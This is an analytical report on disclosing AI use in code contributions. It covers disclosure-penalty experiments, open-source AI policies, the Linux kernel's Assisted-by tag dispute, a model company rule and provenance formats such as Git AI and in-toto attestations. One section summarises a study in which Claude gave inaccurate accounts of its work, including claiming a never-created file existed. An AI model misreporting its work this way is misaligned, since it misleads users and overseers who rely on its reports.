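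Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure by showing people the same work with different statements about its origin. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers rated a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, with or without AI. They rated the author's competence 9% lower if they were told that AI had helped. Dataconomy (2025) reports average ratings of 6.18 with AI and 6.80 without it on an 11-point scale, and a larger drop of 0.83 points when the author was a woman.

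The penalty for disclosing AI use looks general outside software. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use fell by 20%, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and gentler wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

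*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found a different result at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 of its engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the author's job title and whether the commit message stated that AI had assisted with the code or that it had not. Disclosing AI use changed the author's competence rating by −0.034 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). The penalty in the 1,026-engineer experiment would be about −0.28 on that scale, well outside the interval. A senior job title raised the competence rating by 0.178 for identical code.

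Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code themselves. That fits the earlier experiment, in which, as Butler and colleagues report, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI and practically vanished among those who had. So the penalty for disclosure in a software team probably shrinks as more of its reviewers use AI. Schilke and Reimann are less hopeful, since in their data the penalty was smaller among people favourable to technology but did not disappear.

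Butler and colleagues' null result also has weaknesses. They did not test whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI, and people who missed it could not have reacted to it. All their participants worked for a company that sells an AI coding tool, where admitting to AI use is presumably easy.

Both engineering experiments also described AI as an assistant to a human author, a milder admission than "an agent wrote this". *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems reviewing research papers did not penalise a statement that AI had assisted, but all of them penalised a statement that AI had done all the work. If human code reviewers react similarly, a rule that requires contributors to disclose the extent of AI use will disadvantage them more than one that requires only a yes or no.

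### Objections

Some maintainers think disclosure is worthless even when it takes no effort. In *AI disclosures provide no value*, seanmonstar (2026) writes that AI-generated contributions are easy to recognise and that "Generated with Claude" adds nothing to the code. seanmonstar trusts people whose earlier work was good, which is a sensible way to judge quality, given how little a marker predicts.

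But maintainers can't judge newcomers by their earlier work, and research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects, though they made under 2% of the commits. A contributor's standing can also mislead. The Microsoft engineers rated the same code higher when it appeared under a senior title. And a maintainer's trust in a contributor doesn't help someone find out, three years later, which model wrote a faulty function. The objection counts against using disclosure to signal quality, but not against using it to trace code.

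*AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) compares documentation to a film's credits, which list everyone who contributed, and a commit to a signed contract, which binds whoever must answer for the result. The blogger therefore credits AI in documentation and keeps that credit out of commit messages, but lets outside contributors do as they like. The aim is to hold people accountable, and the blogger denies hiding anything.

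The Linux kernel already meets this objection by using separate lines for the person and the tool. A credit in the documentation, by contrast, can't be matched to a particular line of code. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) adds that software can easily read trailers, whereas details in a merge request (another name for a pull request) will probably get lost. PeskyPotato also quotes the programmer Xe Iaso, who points out that trailers let a project see which tools cause more trouble over time.

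PeskyPotato also wants markers as a way to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI, and asks developers to keep adding them "so I can decide what to avoid". A developer who wants users or contributors could take that as a reason to leave them out. Where disclosure is voluntary, PeskyPotato will avoid projects whose developers disclose AI use and may end up using ones whose developers don't. Freelancers have a similar incentive because their next job depends on clients' ratings, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work. Honest people are then at a disadvantage, and the marked code becomes a less representative sample of all AI-written code.

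Making disclosure compulsory doesn't remove the penalty, as Schilke and Reimann found, and Gai and colleagues warn that it could hurt groups whose coworkers already doubt their competence. Compulsory disclosure does at least spread the penalty among more people, provided that people comply. The finding that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does is a reason to be open only for someone who expects to be found out. Default markers help more, because a line that a tool adds for everyone reveals little about the person who left it there.

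The penalty also depends on who sees the disclosure and when. Reviewers need to know about AI use while judging the code only if the disclosure is meant to direct their effort. An organisation that mainly wants to trace failures or count AI use could keep the record hidden from reviewers during the review. It would lose any extra care that a marker prompts, though present evidence for that effect is uncertain. Its developers would also have less reason to hide their AI use.

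## Writing the rule: what projects and companies have required

Once an organisation knows why it wants disclosure, it has to decide which uses of AI count, where people should record them, what they should write, and what happens if they don't disclose. Open-source projects make these decisions in public, so anyone drafting a rule can see how those projects' rules have worked.

Few projects have a written rule on AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched the contribution guides and AI policy files of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and were still active in 2026. They found rules on AI in 118 of them.

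| Position on AI | Projects | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permit them without encouraging them | 32 | 27% |
| Discourage or ban them | 26 | 22% |
| Require disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| State that disclosure is optional | 4 | 3% |
| Require a person to oversee the AI's work | 88 | 74% |

About half of the projects with an AI policy require disclosure, but only 6% of all one thousand projects do. Both figures are approximate. Hora and Robbes looked mainly for particular file names and could have missed projects that keep their rules elsewhere, as the Linux kernel does. They also counted Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, as requiring disclosure, although its maintainers only "encourage" it.

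### Which uses of AI count

The simplest threshold for disclosure is any use of AI. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use "in any form", name the tool and say how much it helped. Read literally, this covers a developer who uses AI to complete one variable name. Few people would report that, and if everyone breaks the rule in small ways, it gives them little guidance on when to disclose more substantial use.

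Other projects set a higher threshold for disclosure but don't give a number. Contributors to Hugo, a website generator, must disclose if AI generated "a substantial part" of the contribution. Docusaurus, Meta's documentation tool, asks about a "significant portion", and Oh My Zsh's maintainers ask people to say if they used AI "meaningfully". Hora and Robbes criticise these words as vague. Suppose an agent drafts forty lines for Dana, she rewrites fifteen of them, and the whole change runs to 300 lines. She has to disclose the agent to Ghostty, but she has to disclose it to Hugo only if she considers the remaining twenty-five lines a substantial part of the change.

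In July 2026, a Linux kernel developer posted a list of several levels of AI help to the project's mailing list, from a change made with a single prompt to one that a model wrote and a person carefully reviewed, and asked which of them called for disclosure. The kernel's written rule excluded "basic development tools" such as editors, but that exclusion is less useful now that many editors contain an AI model.

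Projects and companies also have to decide whom a rule covers. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, accept AI-assisted work but not contributions from autonomous agents. HashiCorp, the company behind the infrastructure tool Terraform, lets agents contribute, but asks an agent, or a person using one to submit a pull request, to say so in the title "for expedited processing".

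Terraform's rule is unusual in offering something in return for disclosure, but HashiCorp does not explain whether "expedited" means a quicker review or a quicker rejection. A contributor who suspects the latter has a reason not to disclose. The request also works only if the agent reads the contribution guide and its user has not told it to do otherwise. The rule does not cover the most common case, in which a person has an agent write the code and then opens the pull request personally.

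### Where the disclosure goes

None of the rules that Hora and Robbes quote requires contributors to label individual lines. The maintainers of one project, ZeroClaw, expressly rule out asking for a ratio of AI to human lines. Most maintainers, including those of Microsoft's TypeScript and GitHub's Spec Kit, want a note in the pull request. That suits reviewers, who already read the description. Electron's maintainers prefer an `Assisted-By` trailer in the commit message, which stays with the code.

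Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, takes the opposite approach to Electron. Its contributors must disclose that AI helped, but they may not list AI as a co-author or add an "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailer. This description comes from the Linux news site LWN, whose summary of the policy kernel developer Laurent Pinchart quoted in a July 2026 e-mail to the Linux kernel mailing list.

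No single default can satisfy both projects. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, which violates the Kubernetes rule, so contributors have to turn it off or delete it.

### What contributors have to write

A yes-or-no statement is the easiest disclosure to write. The maintainers of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, require contributors to disclose that they used an automated tool. Ghostty's contributors must also describe in their own words how much the tool helped. These descriptions give reviewers more information but are hard to count or compare.

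The maintainers of picoclaw have a compromise. Every pull request must carry one of three descriptions:

- fully AI-generated, meaning that AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it
- mostly AI-generated, meaning that AI produced a draft and the contributor changed it significantly
- mostly human-written, meaning that the contributor led and AI gave suggestions or no help at all

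Because everyone has to choose, maintainers can treat a blank answer as incomplete and send the form back. Under most other rules, a blank may mean that the contributor used no AI, forgot to disclose it, or never read the rule. The descriptions also leave no honest option for someone who submits AI-written code without reviewing it.

Their weak point is the last category, which combines code written with AI suggestions and code written without AI. It could not help a researcher find purely human code for a comparison or a lawyer rule out AI involvement. A fourth option for code written without AI would fix this.

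Some maintainers prefer not to ask contributors whether they used AI. ClickHouse's maintainers treat AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and leave disclosure to the contributor. The maintainers of Goose, itself an AI agent, write that it would be odd if a contributor had not used an AI agent. Not asking is sensible for a project where nearly every contributor uses AI, provided that nobody will later need to know which model wrote which code.

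### Penalties and bans

A penalty for using AI gives contributors a reason to hide it, whereas a penalty only for hiding it encourages them to disclose. The security organisation OWASP warns contributors to its *Cheat Sheet Series* that maintainers may close or delete undeclared AI work. Deno's maintainers require disclosure but say there is "no penalty for using AI tools". Electron's maintainers say they do not use disclosures to police anyone's choice of tools. By contrast, the maintainer of the game Mindustry threatens to block people who send large amounts of obviously AI-written code.

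Some projects ban AI-written code altogether. The maintainers of PostgREST forbid contributions made with AI assistance, and those of the image editor Aseprite will not merge code that AI wrote or co-wrote. The 22% in Hora and Robbes' table also includes milder positions. Mastodon's maintainers generally don't encourage AI-assisted work, and NewPipe's generally prohibit it for new features and larger changes.

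Maintainers have understandable reasons to ban AI-written code. The maintainers of the photo manager Immich ask people not to open pull requests generated with a model, and report that such code needs a great deal of back-and-forth. But a ban discourages disclosure, because a contributor who admits using AI loses the contribution, while one who says nothing may get it merged. Any AI-written code that enters the project will therefore be unmarked. Maintainers who expect such code to often get past a ban should weigh the loss of disclosure against the reviewing time the ban saves.

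### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

The Linux kernel project adopted a disclosure rule in January 2026, shortened it in the summer and began moving to drop it in October. Its developers argued over these changes on public mailing lists, so the record of what went wrong is unusually full.

Kernel developers e-mail their changes to those lists as patches. When a maintainer applies a patch, the text above a line of three dashes becomes the commit message. Notes below the dashes stay out of Git, and so does the cover letter, an e-mail that introduces a series of patches. A contributor can therefore tell reviewers something without adding it to the code's permanent history.

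The rule came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers. In December the kernel developer Sasha Levin wrote up the agreement in the patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. Under the rule, AI-assisted contributions "should" carry the trailer `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. Levin explained that attribution helps track AI's changing role in kernel development. He also added a notice to the project's README file telling AI assistants that they must read the rule before contributing. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, offered to apply the patch if nobody objected, and did so on 6 January.

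Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had doubted that the project needed a special tag and thought the ordinary text of the commit message would do, according to It's FOSS. He also expected little from any written policy. When another developer wanted firmer language against low-quality AI patches, Torvalds answered that the people who send them do not label them, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

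A further patch, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, added a penalty. Contributors who used "any sort of advanced coding tool" now "need to" add the tag, and leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". The project's guidance then used "should" in one document and "need to" in another, and neither set a threshold.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July Christian Brauner, who maintains parts of the kernel, asked why the project wanted to know which assistant a contributor had used. David Hildenbrand, another maintainer, quoted the message in a reply. Brauner complained that the Git history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and saw no use for the data. He wrote that, apart from core contributors, most people did not bother to disclose. He would have preferred no requirement but offered `Assisted-by: LLM`, which names no product,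 as a compromise.

The next day Brauner went further and proposed leaving the decision to the maintainers of each part of the kernel. He argued that if the information mainly helps reviewers, it doesn't belong in the permanent log.

Jeff Layton then submitted a patch to delete the requirement. His reasons, which appear in Pinchart's reply, were that people did not follow the rule consistently, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the project collected the information. The last objection is the most damaging, because a clear use for the data would have given maintainers a reason to chase missing tags and put up with some advertising.

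Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several parts of the kernel, asked the others not to remove the tag, in a message quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes, because it already helped him with many patches. He wanted to know that a model had been involved, whichever product it was, so that he could review the patch accordingly. If contributors lied when he asked them, he wrote, "that's on them". He thought the way to deal with poor compliance was to get people to comply.

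Pinchart also used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon. He did not need a tag for that, only a readable statement in the cover letter or below the dashes when the patch arrived. He pointed to Kubernetes as a project that already worked this way. Another developer preferred a standard tag because a maintainer can see it at once and search for it.

Hildenbrand thought that both the original tag and the shorter one left out what mattered. He wanted contributors to say what the model had done, from translating the commit message to writing "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Someone who dictates an exact change to a model might as well have typed it, he wrote, and knowing that they used a model does not help him. Two days later he wrote that he could not tell from the tag how a model had helped, or whether one had helped with a patch that lacked the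 tag.

Naming products also posed a practical problem. In a message that Mauro Carvalho Chehab quoted, Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, pointed out that some contributors use unreleased products whose names are not public. Anthropic's undercover mode was meant to solve the same problem, but a generic label solves it without hiding that AI was used.

On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's compromise as a patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He was nervous about applying it without clear agreement because he did not think it was his role to set such a policy. He also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether a shorter tag would end the practice. A contributor can therefore follow the rule and still have a commit that looks like a violation, so the number of tags in Git understates how many people complied.

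Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a more detailed format. His own agent was already adding lines such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which show a reviewer how the model helped without naming a product. He did not ask for the format to be included in that patch, and by August the Linux kernel guidance required only `Assisted-by: LLM`. The new wording addressed the complaint about advertising but not Hildenbrand's concern, and it removed the model version, the one detail that would have helped someone trace a fault.

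### The proposal to drop the tag

At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, the developers agreed that the tag no longer served a purpose. Levin, who had written the original rule, posted a patch the next day to remove it.

The main evidence was a count by LWN, which Linux Stans reports. Of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, the version then in development, 1,884 (about 10%) carried the tag. The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. The two figures can't be combined into a compliance rate, because one is a share of commits and the other a guess about people, who may use a model for only some of their patches. LWN nevertheless thought the true share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher than 10%. The shorter tag was in the guidance by August, so removing the product names evidently had not persuaded many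 people to use it, although some of these commits probably predate the change.

Levin argued in his proposal that many contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Maintainers therefore could not tell from a patch's tags whether AI had been involved. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag most firmly in July, now supported removing it.

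Torvalds also worried that a compulsory tag might put people off using the tools at all, because he thought many were ashamed to admit using them. Not everyone wanted the tag gone, and Shuah Khan still found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the project should introduce `Not-assisted-by` instead, and Arnd Bergmann said that would help him decide whom to spend time helping. A tag for human work would have made a missing disclosure easier to interpret, much as picoclaw's compulsory answer does.

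The 10% figure is weak evidence that disclosure rules can't work, because the kernel project had hardly tried to enforce its rule. Few maintainers asked contributors about AI use. Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it, and the developers chose to drop it.

Pinchart objected on the mailing list that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. His argument has some merit, because a written expectation gives maintainers grounds to reject work from someone who conceals AI use.

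Torvalds replied sarcastically on 13 October that Pinchart should stop using compilers and submit his work in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce. He said the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools, and that he expected people to understand what they are doing.

That is a good answer to a ban on AI, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure, and a project can record the use of a tool without restricting it. A running Linux kernel reports which compiler built it, and nobody takes that as an accusation. Torvalds' own conduct that week supports Pinchart's case. He submitted ten patches written with Claude Code and said that the assistant had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, while he ran the benchmarks himself, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Reviewers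 then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. Torvalds had given them the kind of account that Hildenbrand wanted in July, which was too detailed to fit in a tag.

### What the kernel project has decided

News reports disagree about whether the Linux kernel has dropped its AI tag requirement. Slashdot's headline presents the change as already in force. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, but later says only that the change "seems certain to proceed". On 16 October, Linuxiac warned readers not to mistake the proposal for a merged change. Ten days later, Antipov (2026) still wrote in the headline of *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* that Linux "will stop" asking whether AI wrote the code.

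The reports are consistent if the summit's decision is treated as separate from the patch to carry it out. The developers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag, but in the second half of that month the patch was still a proposal with strong support. None of these reports shows that anyone merged it, and it is unclear whether anyone has since.

Slashdot's headline is misleading in a more important way, because the summit did not decide that contributors may keep their AI use private. Maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, and the suggestion at the summit was to explain this in the cover letter. A separate document on generated content also asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generating tools. Pinchart raised this document in July, and Layton conceded the point and offered to keep a pointer to it. According to Linuxiac, Levin's proposal would leave the document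 unchanged. If the patch goes in, the kernel project will have moved disclosure from the permanent record to the review, much as Kubernetes has.

The change will make it harder to trace defects to AI-written code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, predicts that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced them. This overstates the loss, because with one commit in ten tagged, investigators could already infer almost nothing from a missing tag. The mailing lists have public archives, so an investigator could still look up the cover letter for a suspect commit. That is practical for one fault but slow for finding every commit by a particular model.

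### A model rule for a company

HashiCorp, Microsoft, GitHub and Meta wrote the rules above for contributors to their public projects. A company drafting a rule for its own staff can do more, because it controls their tool settings and can train them. The following rule is for a company that wants to help its reviewers and trace faults later.

1. *We record AI use to help reviewers and to trace faults. We will not use the record to judge anyone's performance.* The kernel's rule gave a reason that few of its reviewers shared, and Layton could fairly ask what the data was for. The promise about performance is there because some engineers rate a colleague's competence lower when they learn that AI helped.

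2. *Disclose any change in which an agent edited files, or in which you accepted ten or more consecutive lines from an AI tool.* Developers know whether either of these happened, whereas they can argue about "substantial". Ten is arbitrary, and another number would do, but two people will apply a number in the same way. The threshold exempts everyday code completion, which would otherwise put a marker on nearly every commit.

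3. *Leave in place the trailer that our tools add to each commit, in the form `Assisted-by: TOOL:MODEL-VERSION`. If a model's name is confidential, use its code from the internal list.* This is the kernel's original format, which kept the model version that an investigator needs. The complaint about free advertising carries little weight in a private repository. The company should set the tools to add the line, and supply a script for tools that can't, so that nobody has to remember it.

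4. *In every pull request, state whether AI wrote none of the code, some of it or all of it, leaving out uses below the threshold. If AI wrote any, add what you checked yourself.* Requiring an answer from everyone removes the ambiguity of a blank. "All" means that the developer typed none of the code, which is easier to judge than picoclaw's "mostly". The sentence on checking gives reviewers what Hildenbrand missed in the kernel's tag.

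5. *You answer for the code you submit and must be able to explain it. An agent may not approve a change or sign off on one.* Most of the projects in Hora and Robbes' study with an AI policy require human oversight. The clause also stops anyone from treating the trailer as a way to pass the blame to a tool.

6. *When you contribute to someone else's project, follow that project's rule. If it bans AI-written code, do not send any.* An employee who carried the company's trailer into Kubernetes would break the rule there. The ban needs stating because the company's name is on the contribution, and its staff should not decide privately that another project's rule is unreasonable.

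7. *If you forget to disclose, add a comment to the pull request. If you deliberately hide AI use, we will treat it as a false statement in a company record.* Correcting a merged commit would mean rewriting shared history, so a comment is the practical remedy. A developer who can repair an honest mistake cheaply has less reason to cover it up. The penalty falls on concealment and never on using AI, as in Deno's rule, and it is more definite than the kernel's warning that an omission "may impede" acceptance.

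8. *After a year, the head of engineering will check which parts of the record people have used and will simplify the rest.* Kernel developers spent months arguing over a field that many of them never consulted. The check should be lenient with the model version, since the tool records it at almost no cost and the fault that makes it useful may take years to appear.

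## Keeping a record that lasts and can be trusted

The model rule relies on a commit trailer, which anyone can edit or delete. A company tracing a fault three years later needs a record that still exists and that it has some reason to trust. Stronger formats range from notes attached to commits to signed statements by the service that hosts the code. They take more work to maintain, and the most detailed ones contain material that a company should not publish.

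### Trailers and notes

A trailer is part of the commit message, so every copy of the repository contains it. It survives a rebase because Git copies each commit's message when it re-creates the commits on top of newer work. It survives a squash merge, which combines a pull request's commits into one, only if the combined message includes the line. Copying a file into another repository does not copy the trailer. If a colleague later edits the code, the trailer stays in the history, but on an older commit.

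`Assisted-by` is a safer label for AI tools than `Co-authored-by`. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005*, a design note from a small software project, rejects `Co-authored-by` for AI tools, and the Apache Software Foundation's guidance, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, defines that tag for people.

Git can also attach a note to an existing commit. It stores notes separately, filed under the commit's identifier, so adding one does not change the commit. A developer who forgot to disclose can therefore use a note to correct the record after the merge without rewriting shared history.

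Storing notes separately from commits also makes them fragile. By default, Git does not upload or download notes, and a rebase leaves them on the old commits. *using git notes for ai context*, a setup guide, lists the commands that change both defaults. Anyone with write access can edit or delete a note without changing the commit's identifier, so comparing identifiers would not reveal the change. If two people write conflicting notes, Git by default leaves the user to reconcile them by hand. The *Git Metadata Project*, by the developers of git-meta, proposes a replacement meant to work better for large projects.

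### Records of individual lines

A trailer covers a whole commit, while Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines the agent wrote. Suppose again that an agent drafts forty lines and Dana rewrites fifteen. Each edit by the agent triggers a small program that compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. Git AI marks the lines Dana writes herself as human. At the commit, it combines these marks into a note that lists the remaining twenty-five lines under the agent's session, with the agent, the model, Dana's name and a link to the session record.

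Git AI then has to keep the note attached. When Dana rebases, squashes or cherry-picks on her machine, Git AI writes matching notes for the new commits, usually within a tenth of a second. Its documentation lists some gaps, including `git mv`, the command for renaming a file. A squash merge on GitHub's website happens on GitHub's servers, which a program on Dana's laptop can't reach, so the project's build system has to carry the notes over.

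Git AI's *Changelog* describes several ways such records fail. Teams lost attribution in squash merges, rebases and pull requests from copies of a project, and the developers eventually rewrote that part of the program. In repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, some notes never reached the server because so many people were writing them at once. Git AI also stopped registering edits, without warning users, when Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names of their editing tools. An earlier fault caused it to count some lines between AI edits as human. Git AI's attribution of a line to an agent is therefore good evidence of AI use, but a missing attribution is much weaker evidence of human work.

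OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help show that Codex is worth its cost, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026). Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI. Git AI stores its notes in an open format in the customer's repository, which limits the damage if OpenAI loses interest in it. But it needs constant repair to keep up with other companies' agents, and OpenAI competes with those companies.

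Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a format, with no accompanying program, intended to let different vendors' tools read each other's records. Each record must have a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges. It can also name the tool, the model and the commit, and link to the conversation. The contributor can be labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" suits lines that Dana reworked, and "unknown" lets a tool avoid counting every unexplained line as human.

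To find out who wrote a line, a reader runs `git blame` to get the last commit that changed it, looks up the trace for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line. Agent Trace also allows a hash, a short code computed from the text of the lines, so that software can recognise the same code after someone moves it to another file, but changing a single character breaks the match. Cursor's example uses murmur3, which is not a cryptographic hash and so offers no protection against deliberate tampering.

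Cursor left two of the hardest problems, where to store the records and what to do after a rebase, to tool builders. agentdiff, an open-source program that uses the format, signs each record and files it under its own identifier instead of the commit's, so the record survives a squash or rebase. Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules back the format, according to con/serve's *git ai*, but it is still at an early stage. *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reported early interest from teams, and in November Cursor still labelled the specification version 0.1.0 and a request for comments. A company could use the format to exchange records, but designing a ten-year archive around it would be risky.

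### Session records and agents' own claims

The line-level formats record which model wrote which lines. An investigator needs the session record to learn what Dana asked for and what the agent tried.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines a project with unusually complete records of this kind. Over 25 sessions and 210 commits, Anthropic's Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of a program that recovers data formats from Apple software, as well as the program's tests. Leith searched the logs for tests that failed, then passed after an edit. An AI model separated genuine mistakes from cases where Claude had deliberately broken the code to try out a test, and a person checked every mistake the model identified.

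In 15 of the 105 cases (14.3%) where Claude wrote code, it introduced an error and corrected it before committing. Four of the errors were in the program itself, eight were in new tests, and three were failures to update existing tests. Git has no record of them. The true error rate was probably higher, because this method finds only errors that a test caught.

Leith also checked what Claude told the user. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, compared about 3,900 statements with the code, the logs and later events. By the Anthropic model's count, Claude was right in 94.3% of its simple factual statements, 91.1% of its explanations of how code worked, and 89.3% of its diagnoses of problems. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of its replies contained at least one error. Design proposals scored 79.4% when every proposal the user turned down was counted as a failure, and 93.4% when those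 were excluded. A person who checked 400 of the verdicts agreed with at least 93% in each category.

In one case, a user could not find a file that Claude had mentioned. Claude said the file was in its own separate workspace, but the file had never existed because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

These results come from one project and one person's way of working, and Leith did not score commit messages separately. Still, they are a reason to check an agent's summary, including when it appears in a pull request. The most reliable parts of a session record are the ones the agent did not compose, such as the log of commands it ran and their output. If Claude reports that all the tests passed, a reader can check that against the test results in the log.

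Session records are stored outside Git, so squashing and rebasing cannot damage them, although the commit identifiers in them may go out of date. Deletion is a bigger danger, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Leith lost some before discovering this. A company that looks for a session only after a fault appears will usually be too late. Public collections are also sparse. Leith found that half of the 205 real repositories in SWE-chat, a dataset of session records, had eight sessions or fewer.

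### A signed attestation for one commit

The records described so far are unsigned, except for agentdiff's, so a reader has to trust everyone who could have edited them. The open framework in-toto addresses this with signed statements about software, called attestations, which it structures in four layers. The predicate holds the facts being asserted, the statement ties those facts to a particular piece of software, and the envelope adds the signature. The bundle groups several attestations together.

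Suppose Dana's company runs a server that receives the agents' logs and writes an attestation after each merge. This is an invented attestation for her invoice fix, with the long identifiers shortened. In a real file, the two type fields would contain web addresses.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "billing",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "3f9c1e7a..." } }
  ],
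  "predicateType": "ExampleCo AI authorship v1",
  "predicate": {
    "tool": "ExampleAgent",
    "model": "model-4.1",
    "aiWrote": "all",
    "submitter": "Dana Reyes",
    "checked": "Read the change and ran the invoice tests",
    "sessionSha256": "a71e04c9...",
    "mergedAt": "2026-12-01T10:42:00Z"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Where the server gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of in-toto's statement format | Fixed by the format |
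| `subject` | The repository's name and the merged commit's identifier | GitHub, after the merge |
| `predicateType` | The definition of the fields that follow | The company's own specification |
| `tool`, `model` | The agent and the model version | The agent's log |
| `aiWrote`, `checked` | How much AI wrote, and what a person checked | Dana's answers in the pull request |
| `submitter` | The person who submitted the change | The account that opened the pull request |
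| `sessionSha256` | A cryptographic hash of the stored session record | The server's own calculation |
| `mergedAt` | The time of the merge | GitHub |

The first three fields and the `predicate` container come from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, and the company chooses what goes in the container. A small project's draft, *Predicate Specification* (2026), has similar contents but also records the fraction of the work that a human did and the instructions that governed the agent.

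The server then encodes the statement as text and puts it in an envelope. *Evidence Envelope*, a manual from the vendor JFrog, describes the envelope's fields. `payload` is the encoded statement, `payloadType` identifies the kind of content, and `signatures` contains the signature and an identifier for the key that made it. The server signs with a private key that neither Dana nor her agent can use. The agent's vendor runs the model, so it would be a better source for the model version, which it could confirm in a separate signed attestation.

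A customer or auditor verifies the attestation in this order:

1. Obtain the company's public key from a source they already trust. A key stored beside the attestation is no help, because a forger could replace both.
2. Check the signature against the payload and its type, and reject the attestation if it fails.
3. Confirm that the payload is an in-toto statement, and decode it.
4. Compare the identifier under `gitCommit` with that of the commit in question. in-toto matches by this value alone, so the repository's name makes no difference.
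5. Check that the predicate type is one they understand, and that they accept this signer's word on the subject.
6. Read the predicate. An investigator with access to the session record can also compute its hash and compare it with `sessionSha256`.

Software usually does most of this. The fourth step is the reason to sign after the merge. If the server signed Dana's commit first and a maintainer then squashed it, the signature would still be valid, but it would apply to a commit that is no longer in the main line.

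### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this statement. The documentation for DevGuard, a security tool, compares the outer layer to a letter's envelope, which is evidence of who sent the letter and that nobody has opened it, whatever the letter contains. JFrog's manual goes too far in calling signed evidence "tamper-proof", because anyone with access to the file can alter it, which makes verification fail, or delete it, which leaves nothing to verify.

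A signed record can still be false or incomplete. If Dana writes that she read the change when she didn't, the server will sign her answer and every check above will succeed. If she pastes ten lines from a chatbot in her browser, the agent's log will not include them. The company's signature on `checked` shows only that Dana gave that answer, so the source of each field matters as much as the key.

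A signature identifies who made a statement and makes it hard to change the statement unnoticed. The date can still be doubtful, because signers can set their own clocks. Sigstore, a free signing service, helps with this by issuing short-lived certificates tied to a person's login and recording them in a public log, as Morrison describes in a 2026 draft on identity in commits. Attested Delivery adopted a similar method, but only for commits that an automated workflow makes on GitHub, not for those from a developer's own machine.

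### SLSA's source track

SLSA is a framework of security levels for software supply chains. Version 1.2 added a set of levels for source code, the Source Track, according to SLSA. SLSA's *Source* defines four of them:

- Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git.
- Level 2 requires the hosting platform to preserve a branch's history and to issue an attestation whenever the branch changes.
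- Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, such as mandatory tests.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

At Level 2 the hosting platform keeps the record, so it does not depend on a developer's laptop. The platform must also block anyone from overwriting the protected branch, so a trailer that reaches the main branch is safe there. But SLSA allows a platform to make no claims about work on an unprotected branch, and Dana could strip the trailer there before the merge.

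None of the levels requires a record of AI use, but a company can add its own property to the platform's summary if the name begins with `ORG_SOURCE_`. For example, it could configure the platform to reject any pull request that leaves a question about AI use unanswered, and publish a property showing that this check was on. Outsiders would then have good evidence that every developer answered, but not that they answered truthfully.

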